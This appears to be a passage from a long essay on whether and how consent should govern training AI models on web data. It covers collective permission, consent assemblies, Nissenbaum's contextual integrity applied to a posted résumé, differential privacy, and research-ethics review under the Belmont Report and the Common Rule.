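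Ben's case is a strong argument that Adam's consent cannot justify everything a company does with Adam's data, but a much weaker argument against asking Adam in the first place. Lapine, the artist who found her medical photographs in LAION-5B, complained about her own pictures, and her complaint did not depend on what anyone might infer about other patients.

### Permission from a group

If data about one person affects many, perhaps the many should decide together. Viljoen gives this idea a theoretical basis, arguing that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble and relate to each other, and only secondarily to learn about individuals. A person has a vertical relation with the company that collects her data, and horizontal relations with everyone the data groups with her. Privacy law deals almost entirely with the vertical relation, as do most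 proposals for reform, whether they would give people more control over their data or a share of the money it earns.

On the usual account, data collection is wrong because it undermines a person's ability to form and direct herself. Viljoen thinks it is also wrong when it creates or worsens inequality between groups, as when the rich get convenience from the same technology that subjects the poor to surveillance. She therefore wants democratic institutions to decide what companies may collect and use. These institutions might approve a use that benefits the public even though some of the people in the data would have refused. Such approval is quite different from consent in the ordinary sense, in which a person gives up a claim of her own.

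Indigenous peoples have the most developed practice of collective permission, partly because of cases like the Havasupai tribe's. Starting in 1990, Arizona State University researchers took blood from members of the tribe to study diabetes. The consent forms referred broadly to medical and behavioural disorders, and researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. Some of this work contradicted the tribe's account of its origins, which injured the whole community, not only the people who gave blood. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples.

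In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a people should benefit from data about it and have the authority to govern that data. Those who use the data should be accountable to the people and put its rights and wellbeing first. The Alliance wrote the principles in response to FAIR, an earlier set of guidelines for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR does not address who might object to the reuse.

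Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has applied similar ideas to AI. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud, and in ten days it gathered more than 300 hours of recordings to train speech recognition for their language. The speakers knew what the recordings were for. Te Hiku holds them as a guardian for the community and has turned down companies that wanted to buy access. This is collective permission for training data, but it relies on a community with a shared language and an institution that its members already trusted, which people who have reviewed restaurants on the same website, for example, don't have.

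Others have proposed similar institutions for internet users in general. In *Emerging models of data governance*, Micheli lists data cooperatives and public data trusts among four alternatives to the dominant model, in which platforms collect data and profit from it. In a cooperative, members pool their data and decide jointly who may use it. In a trust, a trustee manages the data or the rights to it and has a duty to act for the people it came from. A data union would bargain with companies by threatening to withhold its members' data, as a trade union threatens to withhold labour. Kyi and colleagues cite research on such data strikes and on deliberately spoiling data so that models trained on it perform worse.

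These bodies can bargain only over what they control. A photographers' union could keep next year's pictures off the open web, but it could not withdraw those developers have already copied. It would also need a very large membership, since leaving out a thousand people's pictures hardly changes a model trained on billions of images.

Collective licensing has the longest record. Radio stations pay a music-licensing organization such as ASCAP one fee for its whole catalogue, and it divides the money mainly by how often stations play each song. AI developers have no obvious equivalent of a play count, because they cannot easily tell how much one picture contributed to training. Equal shares would be simple but small, since a billion dollars divided among CommonPool's 12.8 billion pictures comes to about eight cents each. Licensing also covers only people who own a copyright. The designer and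 the friend who took her portrait might both be paid for the résumé, but the former manager whose phone number is on it would have no say.

### Consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies, which would decide whether companies may use people's data for a given purpose when those people have no organization. The proposal is based on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public study a question and make recommendations, as Irish assemblies did on abortion and same-sex marriage.

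A company or regulator would first submit a written request explaining what it wants to do, why, and the likely effects. A neutral body, perhaps the national data protection authority, would run the assembly. For an ordinary citizens' assembly, organizers invite roughly 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. From those who accept, they draw 30 to 200 by lottery so that the group matches the population in age, gender, income and similar traits. They exclude politicians and anyone with a professional interest. Kyi and colleagues would also balance the group by attitudes to privacy and hold separate assemblies for people the use might affect differently.

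Members would then hear from and question the company, independent engineers, lawyers and campaigners. This can take a day or two for a simple matter, while an assembly on a major political question typically has about 100 members who meet for around 20 days. Neutral facilitators would lead the discussion, much of it in small groups so that shy members speak too. The assembly could accept the request, accept it with conditions such as a time limit on storage, or reject it. It would pass on only recommendations that at least 75 percent of members supported, and regulators or companies that did not follow a recommendation would have to explain why in public. When the technology or the law changed, organizers would convene a new assembly with new members.

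Kyi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented scenario, an exercise in what designers call speculative design. A start-up offers several platforms money for pictures their users have uploaded. The assembly includes people who never used the platforms, because they may appear in other people's pictures, and a separate assembly brings together women and racialized people. The assembly refuses the offer, mostly because users could not have known about generative AI when they accepted the platforms' terms. An expert on citizens' assemblies checked that the procedure was realistic, but the researchers made up the result, so the scenario illustrates how an assembly might reason and is not evidence of how a real one would decide.

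Past assemblies give some reason to think the procedure could work. One study that Kyi and colleagues cite found that more than 90 percent of members supported three-quarters of the policies proposed in such assemblies. They also cite research suggesting that members are hard to manipulate. On AI, they mention a 2024 German panel on disinformation and the alignment assemblies that the Collective Intelligence Project organized with Anthropic and OpenAI to ask what the public wants from AI. None of these decided whether companies may train on what people have posted. A panel on that question would be fairly cheap compared with a large model, and it might well reach a conclusion that neither side expects.

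### Outsiders, dissenters and money

A collective decision needs a defined group of people to make it, and training data does not come with one. CommonPool contains pictures from all over the world, so an assembly in Germany would be deciding about pictures of Brazilians. An assembly of a platform's users would leave out people like the designer's manager. Kyi and colleagues suggest including non-users, which helps with that, but it is unclear whether this would cover Ben, who is affected only because a machine will later compare him with Adam.

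A purely random panel can easily miss small groups. If one person in a hundred has a rare illness, the chance that a random panel of 100 includes no one with it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. Organizers can reserve seats, but only for groups they have thought of.

Under the 75 percent rule, the outcome also depends on the rule already in force. Suppose 70 of 100 members want to allow training and 30 do not. The assembly then makes no recommendation, and the existing rule stays. If companies needed permission, the 30 have kept that requirement in place. If companies were free to go ahead, 30 members who opposed a ban could block it in the same way.

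Some people will disagree with an assembly's decision. Ploug argues that an ethics committee cannot weigh risks on behalf of an individual because it does not know everything she values, and the argument applies equally to an assembly of strangers. Kyi and colleagues concede that collective consent reduces individual autonomy. They would let people opt out, and suggest that assemblies might set defaults that individuals could then change. This is probably the best version of the proposal, but opting out takes knowledge and effort, so individuals would still carry part of the burden that the assembly was meant to remove. Under this version, the assembly decides what happens to people who say nothing, and a refusal like Lapine's stands whatever the majority thinks.

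Nordic copyright law has worked this way for decades. A licensing organization that represents enough authors can license the works of authors who never joined, and in many cases those authors can opt out. The arrangement is more acceptable for broadcasts and photocopies than it would be for family photographs, because authors who overlook the notice lose little and can still collect their share of the fees.

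Money can sometimes replace permission. In the United States, once a songwriter has released a recording of a song, anyone may record a cover by paying a fixed royalty, even if the songwriter objects. This seems fair because the songwriter's main stake in other people's versions is income. Some illustrators might accept similar terms for training. A royalty would not address Lapine's objection, since she wanted her photographs to stay in her file. Payment can also make consent less free, because people who need the money find it harder to refuse.

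Paying the source also doesn't help the people the data affects later. LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* imagines someone who lets Google collect her data "even under gold standard consent, even for a wage". Google can still use what it learns to profile other people who share her traits. Similarly, even if the company paid Adam generously for his tattoo pictures, the police would still detain Ben.

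## The view that the norms of the original setting still apply

The graphic designer attached no conditions to her résumé when she posted it in 2016, because people who hire already know most of them. An employer may show a résumé to a colleague and call the applicant's former manager, but may not sell the manager's number to a telemarketer, even if he never promised not to. On the view that the norms of the original setting still apply, a company that trains a model on the résumé has to follow these unwritten rules, even though the résumé is on the open web, or give a good reason for departing from them.

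The need for consent is only one of the rules a setting can have. A doctor may report a case of measles to the health authorities without the patient's consent, and few patients would feel wronged, though they would if she told a newspaper.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

Helen Nissenbaum calls this theory contextual integrity. She wanted to explain why people object to street cameras and other surveillance in public, even though a camera records only what any passer-by could see. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that older theories of privacy do not explain this satisfactorily. Nissenbaum drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that society consists of separate spheres, each with its own rules for distributing what people value there. Money may buy a car, for example, but not a court's verdict. Nissenbaum extended this idea of separate rules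 to information.

Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that the 2004 article describes two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine which information people may reveal or ask for in a setting, and norms of distribution determine where it may go next. A patient may tell her doctor how much she drinks, and the doctor may pass this on to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Parks and shops have such norms too, so someone who walks through a park has not agreed to unlimited collection and sharing of their information.

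Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, turned this into a full theory. On her account, the right to privacy is neither a right to control information nor a right to keep others from it. It is a right that information about us flows appropriately, where a flow is any passing of information from one party to another. Five parameters describe a flow:

- The sender is whoever passes the information on.
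- The recipient is whoever gets it.
- The subject is the person the information is about.
- The information type is what kind of information it is, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a home address.
- The transmission principle is the condition under which it passes. Consent is one such condition, and others include confidentiality, reciprocity, sale and legal compulsion.

Nissenbaum (2019) warns in a later article, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, that a description is ambiguous if it leaves out any of the five parameters. People's roles also matter, because a doctor has duties that a stranger lacks. Street cameras show how easily people overlook a parameter. On the street, we can see the people who are looking at us, but we lose that reciprocity when the viewer sits behind a screen. Defenders of cameras overlook this loss when they say that nothing has changed because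 anyone on the street could already see us. Similarly, ten shoppers who each glance into your cart on a different day learn much less than one company that records all ten trips.

### The two-stage test

Someone who applies the theory to a new practice describes the old and new flows by the five parameters and checks whether any change breaks an established norm. If one does, the new practice is a *prima facie* violation, meaning a violation unless something justifies it.

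She then evaluates the departure in three layers. The first is the interests of everyone affected, including who gains and who loses. The second is ethical and political values such as fairness, autonomy and free speech. The third, which other theories of privacy mostly lack, is the purposes of the setting itself. Patients who fear that employers will see their records may lie to their doctors or stay away, so a leak damages medicine as well as the patient. The same reasoning can override a patient's wish for secrecy, because reporting infections helps to stop disease, which is also a purpose of medicine.

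Nissenbaum initially favors the established norm because she presumes that it represents a compromise people have already reached between competing interests. She accepts, though, that a new flow of information can turn out to be better.

### The résumé as posted and as training data

The table compares the designer's original posting with a company's use of the stranger's copy, which reached the company through CommonPool.

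| Parameter | Posting in 2016 | Training | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The designer | The stranger, then the image-sharing site, with Common Crawl and CommonPool supplying the link | Yes |
| Recipient | Employers and recruiters | An AI developer | Yes |
| Subject | The designer as applicant and the manager as referee | The same two people, no longer in those roles | Partly |
| Information type | Work history, contact details, a portrait and a referee's number | The same, plus anything the developer infers | Depends on the model |
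| Transmission principle | Offered so that employers can consider her for a job | Copied automatically, without notice, for whatever the developer chooses | Yes |

Using the data for training clearly departs from the norms of hiring. The stranger had already departed from them by copying the picture, but that doesn't excuse the developer for departing from them again. The comparison with hiring norms also covers the manager, whom the argument from publication left out. He gave the designer his number so that employers could call him about her, and that doesn't entitle a developer or a telemarketer to use it.

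For the evaluation, suppose that a university laboratory trains a model on CommonPool to study which kinds of training data work best, which is what the curators released it for. The researchers gain, and so does anyone who benefits from better public knowledge of these models. The designer gains nothing in particular and loses little if the model learns only what résumés look like, but each laboratory that downloads the pictures has another copy of her phone number. Free inquiry counts in favour of the project, as does openness, since outsiders such as Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool only because it was public. The fact that nobody told the designer counts against the project.

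The purposes of hiring are harder to apply. Hiring works better when applicants describe themselves fully and honestly. Most would probably write the same résumé after hearing that a laboratory had trained a model on old ones, but not if the model revealed their phone numbers. So the research seems acceptable if the laboratory removes contact details and limits who gets copies. This conclusion depends on a guess about how applicants would react and on a disputed reading of the theory. Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* summarizes the theory as saying that a suspicious flow of information may be acceptable if it advances either general values or the purposes of the setting. Prégent's *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (2025) summarizes it as requiring the flow to respect and promote the values of the setting. The laboratory's model adds to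 knowledge but does nothing for hiring, so it is acceptable on Diamantis's reading but not on Prégent's.

Now suppose a company uses the same résumés to train a tool that ranks job applicants. Employers save time and the company earns money. Applicants who resemble people with successful careers benefit, while others lose interviews without learning why. Equality is a major concern here, because many of the résumés that Hong and colleagues found included a birth date, marital status or religion, and the tool could learn to use these details.

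The company could nevertheless claim that its tool serves the purpose of hiring, which is to match people to jobs. A critic would answer that hiring should also give each applicant fair consideration based on what she chose to present, and that applicants who knew about the tool would start tailoring their writing to it. Both descriptions of hiring are reasonable, and the verdict depends on which one the evaluator adopts. Given the presumption in favour of the old norm, the company's defence probably fails unless it can show that its rankings are fair.

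An evaluator who looked only at the purposes of hiring would favor the ranking tool over the laboratory's nearly harmless model, which is a good reason to keep all three layers. If a third company used the portraits for a face search engine like Clearview AI's, that use would fail on every layer. It would expose people to stalkers and make it harder to go about in public unrecognized, and applicants who heard of it would stop including portraits.

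The five parameters also don't cover how a recipient uses data, which matters for training. If a company trains a harmless research model on its stored copy of the résumé and a year later trains the ranking tool on the same copy, all five parameters stay the same because no data has changed hands. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped to formalize the theory, urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and she wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can get around limits on sharing data by buying the firm that holds it. Most disputes about training concern what a developer does with data after it arrives, so the theory seems to need this addition.

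### Information that companies infer

The ranking tool creates information that was not in the résumé, namely how employable the designer seems. Nissenbaum compares such inference to a food chain, in which higher-order data feeds on lower-order data. The American retailer Target, for example, worked out from purchases which of its customers were pregnant. Data brokers also invent categories, such as "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth in the countryside.

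Companies usually reason that if they lawfully hold the lower-order data, they may infer what they like from it. The loose rules about vitamin and toiletry purchases would then also apply to the pregnancy that Target inferred from them. Common sense suggests instead that strict rules about pregnancy should limit what a shop does with its sales records. Nissenbaum holds that norms do not transfer automatically in either direction, and that the technical steps of an inference have no bearing on whether it is acceptable. Anyone assessing an inference has to describe the new flow of information by its five parameters and evaluate it like any other.

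She compares this with fertilizer. Farmers buy ammonium nitrate freely, but people have also made bombs from it, and no one would defend a bomb by saying that each ingredient was harmless. Its known use in bombs has led to rules about the fertilizer itself. In 2011 the United States government proposed requiring buyers of large amounts to register.

This approach handles Viljoen's example of Adam, whose tattoo pictures led the police to detain Ben, better than individual consent does. In Nissenbaum's terms, the tattoo software creates a new flow of information, with Ben as the subject, the police as the recipient and gang membership as the information type. An evaluator can condemn that flow whatever Adam agreed to, and can also conclude that tattoo pictures need tighter rules, as with fertilizer.

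Nissenbaum admits that her theory has trouble with what she calls data primitives, signals that mean nothing on their own. A manufacturer of smart building controls told her that his system raised no privacy concerns because it recorded only light, temperature and movement. But someone could use these readings to work out who was in which room. People have norms about being watched at work but not about temperature readings, so the theory has no established norm to compare the collection of these readings with.

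Training raises a similar difficulty. It turns the résumé into tiny changes to millions of numbers, and nobody can say what any one change means or whom it is about. Information about the designer has then reached the model's users only if they can extract it. Nissenbaum offered no complete solution, but she proposed that companies open such inferences to inspection and bear the burden of proving that the results do no harm and meet people's expectations.

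### What privacy would mean for a language model

Hannah Brown and colleagues brought these ideas to language models in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), which Orrù discusses. They criticized the two usual methods of protecting people in training data. One is sanitization, in which developers remove private details before training. The other is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result. Formally, a training method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for any set $S$ of possible models,

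$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the model would have come out much the same without the record, so it can reveal little about it.

Brown and colleagues objected that both methods assume developers can define private information, recognize it and separate it from the rest. Whether a phone number is private depends on where it appears and who is using it. A plumber's number belongs in an advertisement, for example, but a referee's does not. Differential privacy avoids this problem by treating every record alike, but its guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If the designer's résumé is in the data once and $\varepsilon = 1$, including it makes any outcome at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. If strangers have posted ten copies and each counts as a separate record, the limit rises to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which gives her almost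 no protection.

"What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?" argues that a model is privacy-preserving only if a user's data can never appear, or be inferred, outside the context where the user expected it. This is stricter than Nissenbaum's theory, which compares a new use of information with the norms of its original setting and then evaluates whether any departure is justified. The stricter standard omits the evaluation, so it would forbid a model to repeat a safety warning from one forum to readers of another. Text written for everyone, such as encyclopedias and government notices, causes little trouble under this standard.

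Developers, including K2-V2's, still rely on sanitization, but researchers have begun to examine the norms that models themselves apply. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025), which summarizes a conference on contextual integrity, describes an experiment by Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu. They had several language models rate how acceptable various information flows were, using short descriptions from earlier surveys of people. The models' ratings differed, especially on conditions such as consent, and small changes in wording altered them. Developers therefore can't yet rely on a model to judge what it may reveal.

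### Whether the test gives an answer

The legal scholar Michael Birnhack complained in 2011 that the test looks neutral but requires value judgements at many steps. The sociologist James Rule went further in *Contextual Integrity and Its Discontents* (2019), doubting that conscientious analysts with the same facts would reach the same conclusions, since they would have to agree on the meaning of terms like justice and democracy.

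Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, objects to two steps in Nissenbaum's approach. The first is choosing an older setting for comparison. In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum compared web searches with searches in a library, where librarians keep readers' records confidential, and concluded that search companies should do the same. But she had described both as public repositories of knowledge, which also describes newspapers, television and the Yellow Pages, and none of these has a norm of confidentiality. The second step is borrowing norms from another setting, which Prégent thinks undermines the theory because Nissenbaum holds that norms get their authority from having developed in their own setting.

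The other step is to decide which norm prevails within a setting. American librarians had a professional code of strict confidentiality, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the USA Patriot Act gave the government access to library records. An evaluator who treated the statute as the prevailing norm would have approved of the surveillance that Nissenbaum criticized.

In the résumé example, a company could exploit both steps. Instead of comparing the designer's post to a job application, it might compare it to a notice on a supermarket board, which anyone may read and photograph. Nissenbaum answered part of this objection in 2019, when she wrote that an evaluator doesn't need an older counterpart and can map a new flow and then directly assess the interests, values and purposes involved. Prégent replies that a company that chooses a lenient comparison may never reach that assessment,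 because nobody will have flagged its practice as suspicious.

This worry seems overstated for CommonPool. Nobody who pins a notice to a supermarket board expects a machine to photograph every board in the world, so the comparison would flag the training flow anyway. The evaluation is much less certain, as the ranking tool showed. Nissenbaum responds that other theories also leave room for dispute, and people do argue about what counts as consent. But consent theories have easy cases, such as a company that collects data in secret. Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, doubts that contextual integrity has any, because every departure from the original norms is then judged by balancing values, and a company can always find a value that its practice serves.

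### Vulnerable people

Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, in *The Politics of Privacy Theories* (2020), objected that norms tend to reflect the people who had a say in them. Suppose a woman has left a violent husband and posts a résumé that names her new city. Under hiring norms, a city is an ordinary detail, as it is for most applicants. An evaluator who thinks of the usual applicant would miss her main concern, which is that her husband could find her.

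Nissenbaum could reply that the evaluation includes the interests of everyone affected, so a careful evaluator would think of this woman. That is true only if the evaluator knows that such people are in the data, and a developer with 12.8 billion pictures knows almost nothing about anyone in them. The presumption in favour of old norms makes the problem worse. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may call the presumption naive, since some norms last because they suit the powerful, and she hopes that the evaluation will expose such norms.

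Other researchers want to build more protection into the theory. Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin propose a minimum standard of human dignity for every setting, according to Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider. They take it from the capabilities approach, a philosophical theory about what people need to be able to do and be. A flow of information would be unjust if it pushed anyone below the minimum in any one capability, such as bodily health or relationships with others, and gains in another capability could not make up for it. Gianclaudio Malgieri proposes parameters for vulnerability, with a lower threshold for treating someone as vulnerable where the imbalance of power is greater. A fixed minimum would have helped Lapine, the artist whose medical photographs ended up in LAION-5B. It would also mean accepting that some rules don't vary with the setting, which Roemmich and colleagues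 argue Walzer himself came to accept.

### What judges would do with it

American privacy law mostly requires companies to give notice and get users to click to agree. Scholars have been much more receptive to contextual integrity. Diamantis found that, of 151 legal publications since 2019 that mention it, only ten criticized it and preferred another framework. In his article, he predicts what would happen if courts adopted it.

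Even if judges are fair, as Diamantis assumes, they still have to decide what kind of setting a dispute belongs to, and the parties will describe it differently. Nissenbaum likens Google's search engine to a library, while Google might call its users consumers of a service. Even if a court accepts the library comparison, Google's lawyers could point out that libraries ask for identification. Diamantis had to show his driver's licence to get his son a library card, so Google could argue that it may ask everyone for a licence before allowing a search. With so much room for argument, the side with better lawyers and experts will tend to win, and that will usually be the company.

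He also expects judges' mistakes to accumulate on the side of allowing too much. If a judge wrongly forbids a practice, the company can change a detail and try again, but a practice that is wrongly allowed spreads, people get used to it, and it becomes the norm for the next case. Suppose, for illustration, that judges wrongly approve a harmful practice one time in ten and that companies bring ten variants of it to court. The chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent.

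Diamantis allows that contextual integrity may be the best theory available. His argument is weaker against the version of it that makes developers justify a new use before they start. In his scenario, an injured person has to notice the practice, hire a lawyer and sue, while Nissenbaum puts the burden of proof on whoever processes the data. Companies would still have the better experts, but they could no longer go ahead just because nobody had objected.

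He suggests three repairs. Courts could describe settings from the point of view of one party, such as the person the data is about. They could rank the values, perhaps with dignity first. They could also forbid a few practices outright, such as face recognition in public places, even if people get used to them. He worries that these changes would leave little of the original theory. But a test with a few fixed prohibitions would still be useful for all the cases the prohibitions don't cover, and someone like Lapine would care little whether it still counted as the same theory.

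### Whether the open web has settled norms

On Nissenbaum's view, the web carries many settings, and each brings its own norms. A bank, for example, has the same duties to its customers online as at the counter or on the telephone. She would therefore reject the argument a developer might make that the open web never had norms of its own to violate, even though she would agree that the web isn't a single setting.

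Prégent thinks that some technologies, such as the World Wide Web at its launch, upset a setting so thoroughly that the old norms stop giving guidance before new ones have formed. In such cases, she argues, people can use contextual integrity to make judgments only in retrospect. In 2016 nobody had a rule about training image generators on résumés, but people had a general rule that résumés are for hiring, and such a rule can cover uses nobody has thought of. Her argument has more force for material with hardly any norms of its own, such as an anonymous joke that people have reposted for years.

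The web had also developed at least one norm about machines, which was that search engines sent readers back to the pages they copied. In Nissenbaum's terms, the transmission principle was reciprocity. Chowdhury's figures suggest that companies collecting training data send back far fewer readers. This gives site owners a fairly strong complaint, but it doesn't help the designer's manager, who was never part of that exchange.

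Practice can also weaken norms. *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (van de Poel, 2022) criticizes the theory for its built-in conservatism. The legal scholar Lisa Austin had earlier warned that once people are used to public surveillance, a test based on established norms has trouble explaining what is wrong with it. Diamantis describes how a company could exploit this by changing its practices so slowly that no single step looks like a departure. At the 2025 conference, Bilgesu Sumer and her colleagues at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, made a similar point about training data. People have come to expect technology companies to violate their privacy, so a rule that protects only the privacy people expect will protect less each year.

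People can expect a practice without accepting it. Someone who lives on a street with many burglaries expects burglaries, but that does not make burglary a norm there. Surveys in which people rate descriptions of information flows can help distinguish the two if researchers ask what would be acceptable, not only what people think will happen.

The date of posting matters too. The designer posted in 2016, when hardly anyone foresaw this kind of training, and it would be odd if a company's later practices could change the terms on which she had shared her résumé. A developer has a better argument for using a résumé posted in 2026, because the person who posted it probably knows that companies train on such pages. Even then, she may have little choice if employers in her field expect to find applicants online.

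Norms sometimes tighten as well. Americans gave out their Social Security numbers fairly freely until it became clear how much fraud this allowed. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 led to widespread demands for limits on government access to telephone records. These cases count against Diamantis's claim that norms move only toward less privacy, though the norm for Social Security numbers took decades to change, and in both cases scandal did more than any test. Legislation can also tighten norms. Orrù gives the example of European rules on cookies, which have taught people that tracking should not be the default, despite the bad consent banners.

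This leaves open who should carry out the evaluation. CommonPool's curators could have described the information flows and weighed the interests of the people in the pictures before releasing the dataset, but they would have been judging their own project. A commercial developer would likewise be deciding whether its own product did enough good to justify departing from the original norms.

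## The view that independent review can stand in for consent

Medical researchers have long needed independent approval for their projects. Suppose a hospital has kept blood from 40,000 patients, many of whom have since moved or died, and a virologist wants to test it for a new virus. Because she wants the study to happen, she takes her plan to a committee with no stake in it. If the risk is low and she has no realistic way to reach the patients, the committee may let her proceed without their consent.

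AI training could work the same way. On this view, developers should ask for consent by default and may skip it only when the risk is low, asking is impracticable, and an independent reviewer has confirmed both. If the reviewer agreed, a company could train on the graphic designer's résumé without asking her, which would not be allowed under the view that a new use needs new permission.

### The Belmont principles

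The American rules go back to a national commission that Congress set up in 1974, after the Tuskegee syphilis study became a scandal. Researchers in that study had watched the disease progress in poor Black men and kept effective treatment from them. The commission published the Belmont Report in 1979. Its text, which the United States health department (HHS) provides online as HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles:

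- Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to. The requirement of informed consent comes from this principle.
- Beneficence means doing no harm, and making the possible benefits of research as large and the possible harms as small as one can. Reviewers therefore weigh a study's risks against its benefits.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Researchers should not choose people because they are poor, confined or easy to get hold of.

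The commission accepted that researchers sometimes have to hold information back, for example when people would behave differently if they knew what a study measured. But it wanted reviewers to separate these studies from ones in which telling people would only inconvenience the investigator. CommonPool's curators could not have written to everyone behind 12.8 billion pictures, but a social network that wants to train on its own users' posts can message each of them, so it has less excuse for not telling them.

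The principle of justice also poses a problem for developers, who use web pages largely because they are easy to get. Developers can answer that the people who wrote the pages also get to use the chatbots. This reply is fair for someone who once reviewed a restaurant, but weaker for an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator.

### Who counts as a human subject

The Common Rule put the principles into regulations. HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted it in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017. It covers research, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge.

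A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening in the person's life or interacting with them, as in a drug trial or an interview. A living individual is also a human subject if a researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information about them, even without contacting them.

Information is private if it concerns behavior in a setting where the person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording, or if she provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out.

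Suppose a federally funded university laboratory trains a model on the designer's résumé. She published her work history herself, so it is hardly private. The résumé also lists the name and phone number of her former manager, who gave her the number so that employers could call him. On a literal reading of the definition, he may be a human subject of the study while she is not.

The definition also fits Lapine's medical photographs in LAION-5B poorly. They are private but came without her name, so a researcher could say he couldn't readily identify her, even though a search with a picture of her face had found them. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) reports concern that AI is making it easier to put names back on supposedly anonymous data. The agencies must reexamine the meaning of "identifiable" at least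 every four years, so they could change this without a new law.

### The exemption for public data and the waiver of consent

Secondary research on identifiable private information is exempt from the Common Rule if the information is publicly available. Researchers can then use it without consent or a committee's approval, even if it is about children. This exemption appears to cover the passports and children's birth certificates that Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool, because anyone can download them. A passport scan still counts as private information, since nobody expects it to become public. An agency might decide that leaked documents are not "publicly available" in the sense the rule intends, although the exemption does not exclude them.

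Researchers whose material is not exempt can ask an institutional review board to waive consent. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not help to review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. To grant a waiver, the board must find and document that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning harm no likelier or greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations;
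- the researcher could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if it uses identifiable information, he could not practicably carry it out with the identifying details removed;
- the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare;
- people will receive additional relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Without the exemption for public data, the laboratory would have to meet these conditions before training on CommonPool. It could easily show that asking everyone was impracticable. It would have more trouble showing that it needed identifying details, because CommonPool's curators found that blurring faces made little difference to model performance. A board would therefore have good reason to require the laboratory to blur faces and remove phone numbers. The board could also require a public notice, since nobody could write to each person afterwards.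 These requirements would be close to what a contextual integrity evaluation recommended for the same laboratory, and much more than the exemption requires.

The 2017 revision also lets researchers ask for broad consent, a single permission for a range of future studies. They must describe the types of research, who might do it and how long the data may be kept. They must also warn people that they may not hear about particular studies, including some they would have refused. A photographer who gave broad consent would know much more about what she was allowing than one who accepted a website's terms in 2012.

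If someone refuses broad consent, no board may later waive consent for the use of her data. This rule protects her refusal, but it also gives researchers a reason not to ask, because those who never ask can still apply for a waiver.

### Why a commercial training run usually falls outside the rules

The Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Similar rules apply to some private companies, such as drug makers, which need a review board's approval for their trials because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates their products. No federal agency requires such approval before a company trains a language model.

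A company can also say that it is building a product rather than contributing to generalizable knowledge. The Belmont commission drew a similar line between research and medical practice, but added that an activity with any element of research should undergo review. By that standard, a developer that publishes papers about its training methods would need to explain why its work should not be reviewed.

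Facebook's experiment on emotions shows how research involving both a university and a company can fall outside the rules that require independent review. For a week in 2012, the company changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds to learn whether this made their own posts happier or gloomier. Academics at Cornell University worked on the study, but Cornell's review board decided that it did not fall under the university's rules because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The results appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2014. After an outcry, the journal printed an expression of concern, noting that Facebook, as a private company, had not been obliged to follow the Common Rule.

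The Congressional Research Service suggests that policymakers consider whether the rule should apply to secondary research that develops AI applications. Extending it to companies would change little by itself. Maryland already requires all research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever funds it, but those rules include an exemption for public data. To affect training on web pages, legislators would also have to narrow that exemption.

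### Harvard students on Facebook

In 2006 a team of sociologists began collecting the Facebook profiles of an entire first-year class at Harvard, about 1,700 students, to study how friendships and tastes develop. Facebook and the university gave permission, and Harvard's review board approved the project, but nobody asked the students for their consent. In 2008 the team released the first part of the data under the name "Tastes, Ties, and Time". The team had removed names and student numbers, described Harvard only as an anonymous university in the northeastern United States, and made users promise not to identify anyone.

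Outsiders worked out within days that the university was Harvard, without needing the data. The public codebook gave the size of the class and listed subjects that few other colleges teach under the same names. It also showed that some home states had only one student in the class, so anyone who knew the college might be able to identify those students. The team soon stopped distributing the data.

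The information ethicist Michael Zimmer criticized the project in *"But the Data Is Already Public"* (2010), whose title is the team's defense. Zimmer pointed out that the team's research assistants were also at Harvard. Many students at the time made their profiles visible to others at their university but not to outsiders, so the assistants could have collected pages that a stranger could not have opened. He also argued that students who share something with friends on Facebook have not agreed to let it appear in a research file.

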